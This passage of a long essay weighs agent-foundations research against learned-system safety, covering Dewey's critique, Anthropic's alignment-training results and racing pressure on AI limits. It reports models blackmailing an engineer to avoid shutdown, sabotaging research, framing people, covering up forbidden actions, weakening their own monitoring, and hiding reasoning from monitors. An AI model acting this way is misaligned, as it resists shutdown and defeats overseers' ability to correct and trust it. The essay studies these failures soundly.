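
He also thought that an AI doing bad philosophy would be a serious risk, but he feared a subtler mistake than choosing CDT. For example, an AI might spend a long time simulating a rival before they bargain over the $10. If the rival knows that the AI will discover its decision and adapt to it, the rival has a reason to commit to accepting nothing below $9.99. It would have less reason to do so if the AI stopped simulating sooner. The extra thinking puts the AI in a worse position, and the AI may not learn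 this until afterward.

Yudkowsky rejected such plans in 2012, comparing them to announcing a program that would solve the problem of free will after a thousand years of processor time. Dai's plan faces a similar objection, because somebody has to recognise good philosophy before trusting an AI to do it. Its advantage is that one success could help with ethics and many other problems besides decision theory.

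### What this means for research priorities

A flawed decision theory costs humanity its future only in a fairly specific set of circumstances. People must first succeed in giving the AI good goals, since otherwise the future is probably lost however well it bargains. The AI must then meet a rival of comparable power before anyone has repaired its theory, and the rival must be able to take nearly everything. The risk is roughly

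*(chance of good goals) × (chance of meeting such a rival) × (chance that the rival takes nearly everything)*

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI has good goals and a 20% chance that a rival could exploit the flaw. If the AI has a 2% chance of meeting a rival, the risk is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.2%. If that chance is 50%, the risk is 5%. Cohen's view depends on the chance of meeting a rival being low, around 2%, because he assumed that the first AI would prevent any others from challenging it. That assumption is doubtful when several companies are building models of similar ability.

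If limits do keep an AI away from this sort of bargaining, decision theory has a small but useful role in deciding what those limits should be, and much of that work can draw on existing theory. Additional effort would do more good checking that the AI really doesn't reason about distant rivals or change its own code. Cohen wanted to move the money within foundational theory, from decision theory to naturalised induction, goals about the outside world instead of the AI's own observations, and keeping a goal intact when the AI's picture of the world changes. He would have been surprised if anyone aligned a very capable AI without solving these problems, and a limited AI needs at least some of the same work so that its limits refer to the right things.

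If people instead let AIs negotiate with one another over large stakes, bargaining becomes a practical safety problem. Even without a complete decision theory, developers could address it by training an AI to reject grossly unfair offers and requiring human approval for any commitment it cannot take back. These measures work when people can follow the negotiation and have time to respond. Better decision theory would help most when AIs predict each other in a fraction of a second, because the other measures work badly there.

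Researchers can start studying that danger with existing models. The paper on the Kimi experiment proposes an exercise in which one team designs more realistic training that pushes a model towards CDT, and another team tries to prevent or reverse the change. Developers would learn from this work whether ordinary training on groups of AIs is already changing how those AIs bargain. Researchers can do it without first settling which decision theory is correct.

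## Does the theory fit the AI systems that get built?

Foundational theory can lower existential risk only if it applies to the AI that people end up building, or at least helps the people who build it. In 2017 Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy estimated how likely HRAD was to help. Assuming that the research had reached a high level of maturity and that people had done relatively little other alignment work, he gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems around the time anyone could first build advanced AI. He lowered this to about 10% when he took other alignment research into account, and he considered the lower figure the right one for making decisions.

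The fall from 20% to 10% implies that Dewey expected other research to make a mature theory unnecessary in half the cases where it would have helped. Both figures assume that the theory is finished. In the illustrative comparison of programmes, theory had a 0.25 chance of fitting the systems built. Using Dewey's 10% instead reduces the share of risk that theory removes from 2.5% to 1%, compared with 4.2% for constrained design.

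### Why Dewey doubted that HRAD would apply

Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's case. He thought AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted what he called a "complete axiomatic approach", in which researchers choose principles because they are attractive in themselves and use them to describe some part of reasoning completely.

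He had found no case in which such a description helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the closest things to finished HRAD work, and neither seemed to have been applicable. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered that a much weaker argument for HRAD than MIRI's own.

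Dewey also thought the finished theory might be too demanding to use. Engineers would have to approximate it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. This could happen with logical induction, whose guarantee covers every efficient trader, but only in the long run. A program fast enough to use might check its prices against only a few thousand traders and would have no protection against the rest.

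An accurate description can be useless in practice. A neural network that predicts its next input could in principle be described as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, in which an ideal predictor considers every possible program. But that description would do little to help an engineer understand why the network keeps confusing two drug names.

Dewey's other evidence was that few AI researchers supported HRAD, even among those he thought most careful about the risks. MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unusual style, which might have put people off, but researchers at CHAI had taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as how to make an AI tolerate correction. Dewey acknowledged that few professional philosophers had adopted MIRI's decision theory either, though he was fairly sure it was a significant advance. He blamed this on social dynamics and poor communication.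 He didn't excuse HRAD in the same way, because a few philosophers who had seriously studied the decision theory thought well of it, and he knew of no similar verdict on HRAD from AI researchers.

Soares replied that AIXI had made little difference because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. He thought the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes gave better examples of useful basic theory. Bayes's theorem, for instance, explains a common trick in machine learning, which is to penalise large weights (the adjustable numbers in a network). For each weight *w*, the training minimises

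*error + w² / (2σ²)*

If the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the data, training with the penalty finds the most probable weights under the prior assumption that weights follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. An engineer can therefore use the theorem to see what assumption the penalty relies on and when the penalty would be a bad idea. Soares expected a good formal model of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way.

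His examples show that very abstract work can help people understand learned systems. But an engineer can add a weight penalty in one line of code and measure the effect the same day. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and nobody had found a similarly quick way to apply it to a trained network.

Christiano saw reasons to think the details of good reasoning are messy, in which case there may be no precise theory to find. Rice and Manheim distinguish this objection from Dewey's doubt, which would remain even if somebody found the theory.

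### The review of five papers

Dewey relied partly on a review that Open Philanthropy organised in 2016. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and one concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves. Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors and one graduate student to assess the technical progress. Four of its advisers (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah) also considered how relevant the work was to AI risk.

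The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The notable exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proof-checking software, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

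The review had several weaknesses:

- No outside academic saw the best result. The fifth item was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, from a presentation.
- The selection favoured newer staff. Open Philanthropy asked for this because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add, and because Christiano had worked on some of the older papers.
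- MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If so, their low marks are weak evidence.
- Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

These points mostly concern how much progress MIRI had made. Logical induction became its best-known success, so the review probably underrated MIRI's researchers. The verdict on relevance is harder to dismiss, because it depended less on which papers the advisers read, and because even excellent research would not help AI developers if it solved a problem they do not have.

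### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey was about 75% confident that other research, mainly "learning to reason from humans", looked more promising than HRAD. This approach, which drew heavily on Christiano's writing, trains an AI directly on how people reason and decide. The system either matches human demonstrations or learns from people's approval of its reasoning.

An AI planning a drug trial may learn to hide side effects if its developers reward it only for getting the drug approved quickly. If they train it to reason as careful people do, it could plan to hide side effects only if people endorsed every step leading to that plan, and somebody would probably object to one of them. Dewey also wanted such a system to recognise unfamiliar or dangerous situations and consult people more often in them.

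The system would not have to imitate human judgement perfectly. Christiano argued that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to tell that they would not approve of an AI killing its user. He imagined that a wide range of imperfect interpretations of human preferences would be close enough to the correct one. An AI with any of them would ask people what they want and avoid manipulating them, so they could correct its remaining errors.

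Dewey had two main doubts about this approach. Learned rules of reasoning might be much harder than formal ones to extend to an AI far more powerful than a person, and some parts of HRAD might be necessary for reliability. However, he thought researchers would probably get some warning. If a lack of basic understanding caused many unexpected problems, a few should appear in weaker systems, and researchers could then turn back to theory. He made an exception for what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

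Despite these views, Dewey was excited about supporting at least some HRAD research. Few other funders or AI researchers were likely to support it, which made a grant more valuable if HRAD turned out to matter. MIRI could also use more money immediately, whereas most other safety research needed staff time as well. Its researchers had recognised the danger from AI early and thought hard about it, so he thought the chance that they were closer to the truth was higher than 1%. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to show whether HRAD was more important than it looked, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

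Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, after considering $1.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. The size of these grants is a poor guide to what Open Philanthropy thought of the theory, because the first grant was also meant to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem and the time its staff had spent on the review.

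### Building safety in or adding it later

Dewey's estimate reflected an older disagreement about whether developers can make a learned system safe without designing it for safety from the start. Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt discussed this with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in October 2013. According to the summary MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky thought that a friendly AI would need a goal its programmers could inspect, and that a record of nice behaviour was not an acceptable substitute.

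In the transcript that Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser compared safe AI to autopilot software, whose engineers use a special architecture because they need guarantees about its behaviour. Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might sell in 10 or 20 years. Nobody would have designed it for safety, and nobody would know exactly how it worked, but Amodei doubted that an AI containing it would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky was basically happy to use such a part if it ran on a well-understood learning method and made no decisions. He became nervous when a trained part chose actions, and much more nervous if those actions included changing the AI itself.

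Yudkowsky's main worry was what he called context change. He trusted statistics as long as the future resembled the tests. Say a machine passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next trial fails is

*1 / (1,000 + 2) ≈ 0.1%*

But this holds only if the next trial comes from the same source as the others. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can at first make people smile only by making them happy. It passes 10,000 tests, then becomes able to produce smiles directly and covers the world with tiny smiling faces.

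Amodei and Steinhardt thought this would be a very strangely built AI. It would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to make them smile at all, so they did not see why its goal would be so crude. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference, but the programmers would have misunderstood its goal. Amodei suggested that an AI with such flaws might also fail to work, and so be harmless. Yudkowsky replied that working is necessary for an AI to be safe, but not sufficient. A system can notice and correct a false belief because it leads to failed predictions, but a wrong goal produces no comparable signal.

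Steinhardt agreed that values were the harder problem. He expected an AI to learn human moral categories so that it could predict people, but saw nothing that would automatically connect those categories to its actions. Yudkowsky thought the AI's concept of what people approve of would also include every way of tricking them into approving.

Later AI systems support Steinhardt and Amodei's views on how people would build powerful AI and how much it could learn about human values. Developers built these systems with statistical learning, and large language models can discuss moral questions in detail. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that if he had to choose between the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and those of a median human, he would probably choose Claude's. This is one researcher's judgement, and he said the choice was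 close, but few people in 2013 would have expected anyone to say this about a system that nobody had designed around a theory of values. Testing Yudkowsky's worry means checking whether good behaviour continues when the context changes.

### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic, which Amodei now leads, trained its Claude 4 models for alignment almost entirely on conversations. This had been enough for models that mostly chatted. But the context changed when the models worked as agents, and they sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair, and it may resort to blackmail.

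Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that when researchers ran a scaled-down version of the alignment training on a smaller model, the rate of such behaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off. They concluded that the training had left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

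In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to fill the gap. They further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The size of each set is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Size of the set | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
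|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples that showed good behaviour without good reasons helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples that also showed good reasoning worked much better. The advice conversations matched the result of the largest set with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though in them a person faces the dilemma and the AI takes no action. The quality of the reasoning was again decisive. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which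 Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. When they skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice also did better than the one trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas on a separate automated assessment that covered many kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released, was trained partly on dilemmas like those in the tests. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with the improved training.

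This supports Yudkowsky's point about statistical guarantees. With enough similar examples, developers can cut the failure rate on a test from 22% to 1%, yet the model may be hardly any safer in other situations. A low score can even make matters worse by hiding a problem the developers would otherwise have seen. But the advice result also supports Steinhardt's view that developers can make a learned system more robust without a formal theory.

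Some of the best results came from intervening earlier in training. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs before teaching them to hold conversations. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The approach is still far from designing an AI around safety, because the network and its basic training method stay the same. It fits Steinhardt's sliding scale, on which developers can add safety at different stages.

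The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. However, the researchers used tasks that discourage harmful behaviour. Training that rewards only success, such as getting a program to run, might be more likely to erode the improvement. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges a similar gap. Its researchers did not test whether their gains lasted through extensive training on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues did see improvements in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, which is better evidence that the methods' effects survive ordinary training.

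They do not fully understand why the methods work, and do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, found in new tests of leading models from several developers.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), written on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some training generalises well but the most obvious kind does not. However, it suggests that seven months after Anthropic published those results, its developers still could not count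 on their training to generalise well. The assessment is more credible because Anthropic would benefit commercially from a more positive one.

### Do theories explain trained networks?

Better theory might help developers predict which training will generalise. Decision theory is the part of agent foundations that researchers have tested most directly on language models. In their December 2024 paper, Oesterheld and colleagues asked models two kinds of question about Newcomb-like problems. The first kind had an answer that everyone accepts, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case, while the second kind had answers that decision theorists dispute. Models that did better on the first kind tended to lean towards evidential decision theory on the second, and a model's attitudes were fairly consistent across question types.

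Because of this consistency, the names of decision theories are useful labels for what models say. The labels don't explain why models give these answers, and human writing on the subject is an obvious source. Neither a 20% nor a 90% rate of one-boxing would show that a network contains anything like the calculations in a formal theory.

The experiment in which training on prisoner's dilemmas moved Kimi towards causal decision theory (CDT) is more encouraging for theorists. Like CDT, the training compared actions while holding the other players' moves fixed. Someone who knew the scoring rule and some decision theory could therefore have predicted which way the model would move without knowing anything about its internal workings. This is a real success, but the prediction required only the familiar difference between existing theories, not the complete account of rational choice that HRAD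 set out to find.

Explaining what happens inside a network has been harder. In 2013 Steinhardt and Amodei thought people should be able to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI without too much difficulty, while Yudkowsky expected it to be opaque at first and only partly transparent later. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to more practical problems. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to research that should help with safety within about 18 months.

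Recent work by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, suggests that the influential theory of superposition made networks look more confusing than they are. The theory holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's conclusion that researchers had misread the main evidence that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, roughly 90% of the neuron components examined had one main function.

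Mowshowitz considers this an important result but does not expect it to solve interpretability soon. It matters for the dispute over HRAD that the correction came from examining real networks and not from a theory of ideal agents. The result also weakens one argument for HRAD, that trained parts are too opaque for anyone to find the goals inside them. But researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still not know what a network will do with a new kind of power.

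### How Dewey's forecast has held up

Nobody can check the 20% and 10% directly, because they describe a mature theory and HRAD never matured, but Dewey's reasons can be checked. He expected HRAD to apply poorly to AI that resembled the machine learning of 2017, especially if advanced AI came soon. The leading systems descend from that machine learning, and their developers have not used HRAD's formal theories to design them or to repair the failures that Kutasov and colleagues studied.

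Dewey said that a large part of his confidence in HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different. For illustration, suppose he gave that possibility an even chance, and thought a mature theory would help in 35% of those cases and in 5% of the others. His overall figure would be

*0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 5% = 20%*

If advanced AI turns out to be a large neural network trained roughly as they are today, only the 5% is left. Halving it again for other research, as Dewey did, gives 2.5%. Someone who now doubts that other research will succeed might undo that last halving, but would still be left with 5%, because the failure of other research would make a theory more necessary without making it more applicable.

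Learning to reason from humans has had more mixed success. Dewey was right that it would suit the AI that people built. Language models learn from human writing and feedback, and the finding that good reasons matter more than good actions is close to what he hoped for. But the reasoning in Anthropic's examples came from an AI following a document written by people, so people approved each step only indirectly.

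His safety argument also requires people to endorse the reasoning that actually produces a decision, and that reasoning is becoming harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If the drug-trial planner can work out that hiding side effects would help without writing this down, a reviewer may approve every written step and never see that reasoning.

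Dewey's expectation of early warnings has held so far. Models misbehaved in tests before they were powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and researchers noticed and investigated. He thought such failures might also reveal a need for HRAD. In the blackmail case, researchers found a gap in the training data and filled it with better examples. These early warnings do not rule out a treacherous turn, since early tests would not reveal one.

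Soares could fairly reply that MIRI's warnings have held up better than its mathematics. In his 2017 exchange with Dewey, he listed several kinds of failure he considered predictable, including an AI that has an incentive to mislead its programmers. Lindsey now describes models that tried to cover up forbidden actions. But Soares based the list on a general picture of powerful optimisers, and said there was usually no simple link between a given failure and a specific HRAD problem. People can therefore accept the warnings and still doubt that solving the HRAD problems would have prevented the failures.

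Dewey also said that an attempt to apply a complete formal description to a real AI system would be most likely to raise his estimate. The follow-up the Kimi researchers proposed would be a modest version of such an attempt. If decision theory helped a team prevent the shift towards CDT, and the effect carried over to negotiations unlike the training game, theorists would have the kind of example Dewey could not find.

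## Do the limits hold when developers compete?

A limit on an AI system lowers the risk only while the developer keeps it in place. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push developers to drop such limits. An AI that acts is more useful to its owner than one that only gives advice, like Karnofsky's tools, and Gwern thinks it will also be more intelligent.

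The economic argument starts from what customers want. A driver who asks Google Maps for a route wants to get to the destination, and would pay more for a car that drives there. Having people check a machine's work also slows the process down, and the delay matters more as the machine gets faster. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to prepare a report and a person takes one hour to check it. Dropping the check saves a tenth of the time. If a newer AI prepares the report in six minutes, dropping the check makes the process eleven times as fast.

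Human checks may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first improved the team's play a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the person's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Agents can also learn more from the same effort because they choose what to look at. Suppose a laboratory can run ten reliable tests to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,024 possible doses. An AI that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and find the dose. If it had to learn from ten evenly spaced tests instead, it would still have about 93 candidates.

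A commenter who works in high-frequency trading thought Gwern had skipped the middle ground between giving advice and full autonomy. Trading programs are among the most autonomous AIs in use, but their owners tightly restrict what they can do. The commenter also saw little danger in letting an AI pick its own training examples. This is a good answer to the argument about learning, since many choices that help an AI learn don't directly affect the outside world. It doesn't answer the economic argument, which applies to any restriction that costs the owner money.

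In later comments, Gwern emphasized more how easily tools turn into agents. Language models learn from text by people who were pursuing goals, so they can write plans and imitate agents even if nobody trained them to act. Developers would have to work to keep them from acting as agents. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool searching for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, because it could be the most effective resource its controller has.

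### A model of the race

A limit that makes a system slower, less capable or more expensive puts its maker at a disadvantage. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how much of this disadvantage firms will accept when they are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays the result. In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and the eventual AGI is more dangerous.

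A much simpler model than theirs shows why. Suppose each firm puts a share *s* of its resources into speed. Its chance of winning is its part of the total speed, and if it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability *s* and destroys the prize. If the rivals' shares add up to *T*, the firm chooses *s* to maximise

*(s / (s + T)) × (1 − s)*

With *n* identical firms, each ends up choosing *s* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1).

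| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 47% |

A firm that can bind itself to go slower changes its rival's best choice. If one of two firms commits to 28%, the other does best by dropping to about 32%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 30%, and both firms are slightly better off. A commitment to 10% would cut the risk to about 19%, but the firm making it would lose almost a fifth of its expected winnings. In this model, a firm will slow down a little on its own but needs an agreement or a law before it slows down a lot.

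Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. For example, suppose the winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 300 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. A firm with an even chance of winning expects 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −55. If it withdraws while its rivals continue and the risk stays the same, it expects −90, so it keeps racing.

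Adding another ordinary firm makes the race riskier in their model. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, lists changes that can make it safer: fewer firms, credible commitments to caution, and a competing government project that puts safety ahead of speed. Giving each firm more resources also reduces the danger when there are few firms, because they can then put more into both safety and speed. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger.

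The model assumes that speed and safety compete for the same money, so it underestimates how likely some limits are to hold. Customers will avoid an agent that deletes their files, so a developer has a commercial reason to prevent that. The model fits best where most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer's customers.

### Agents and restrictions in 2026

Developers now sell agents to the public. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for a competing agent, Meta's Muse, in a month and a half.

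OpenAI launched Dots in September despite known failures in its agents. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that some agents had weakened the safety monitoring meant to watch them.

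Companies have also held back valuable models. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). But this restriction kept models of that class off the market only until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which costs a company much less than withholding the product.

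Governments have imposed longer delays than some developers wanted. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, describes a June executive order that called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a developer that has seen a rival's models withdrawn has good reason to cooperate.

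At the end of November Anthropic made a more unusual sacrifice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time. It also reported that the announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's record-breaking stock market listing, so new shareholders evidently did not prevent the delay. But six weeks is a modest step that a firm in the simple model might take alone, and Amodei thinks voluntary steps are not enough to get every company to join in.

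### Limits on how capable AI may become

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a larger joint sacrifice in *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate for the next stage. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

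An agreement like this needs a measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over *N* tokens

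*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)*

Better predictions give a lower log-perplexity. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. A later model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76, or about 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. The measure is attractive because a test designed for a known ability cannot detect an unknown one. He wants developers to stop at a first limit until they reach a specific milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring a model through its written reasoning.

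Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but objected to basing a limit on this one. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, which has produced large gains in ability with almost no change in perplexity. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

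| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was considerably more capable.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the model's perplexity gets worse but its abilities do not. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it can still be very capable.

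Kaplan's remaining objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous. Companies that cannot improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow progress by studying 19 reasoning models with publicly released weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight reasoning models overall. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies would move staff and computing power into whatever the cap still allowed.

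Pachocki had already listed as a weakness that the measure omits later training, and he proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Kaplan wants to add measures of the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also put independent auditors inside the companies. So they disagree more about how much weight to give perplexity than about whether to have limits. Adding measures makes cheating harder, but it also gives competitors more to negotiate before anyone has to slow down.

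Publishing the figures may affect the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* analyses a model in which developers learn how capable their rivals are. They may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety to get ahead if they discover that they are close. The second effect is stronger when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. OpenAI acknowledged that its figures would show competitors where it stands. For now, the figures show little about who is ahead, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure perplexity on different data.

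### Which limits need coordination

Designers of limited AI can make an agent safer by using a limited system to supervise it rather than replace it. LawZero plans to use Scientist AI this way, as a guardrail. Customers keep the agent, and the only drawbacks for the developer are the extra computation and any useful actions the guardrail blocks.

Anthropic's internal monitoring suggests that monitoring doesn't have to cause many delays. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reported that the company checked more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents, and that the monitors blocked about one in 47,000. Delays that rare would bother few customers. But the figure does not show how many harmful decisions the monitors missed, and a monitor that caught more of them might also block more harmless work. Kaplan expects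 that developers can strengthen separate monitoring models as the agents improve.

Supervision may still depend on developers slowing down. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to use monitored AIs to keep control of stronger ones. Mowshowitz points out in *Being Against Handoverism* that this plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

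Limited systems can also serve as research tools. A scientist who wants a reliable estimate of whether an experiment is dangerous may not need an AI that can take actions such as sending email. A limited system does not have to outsell agents if a charity or government will pay for it, as Canada and Germany are doing for LawZero. This approach requires no agreement among competing developers, but their agents remain as dangerous as before unless the research helps make them safer.

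Governments can require limits that firms would not keep voluntarily. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from California's governor that would let the state order a model's shutdown in an emergency and require continuing independent evaluation of major developers. The state could also cap the computing power that a company gives to AIs doing AI research. None of this is law yet. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Requiring the wait by law would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting, because every competitor under the same law would have to wait too.

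Laws need good measurements too. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of the computing power used in training. Developers now get much of their progress from other methods, and rules based on computing power may miss these.

| Use of limits | Who has to coordinate |
|---|---|
| A cheap guardrail on an agent | Nobody, although a shared standard would help |
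| A guardrail that blocks many useful actions | Competing developers, or a government |
| A specialised research tool | Nobody, if somebody will fund it |
| A legal limit | Developers under that law, and perhaps other countries |
| An agreed cap on ability | All the leading developers, with some means of checking |

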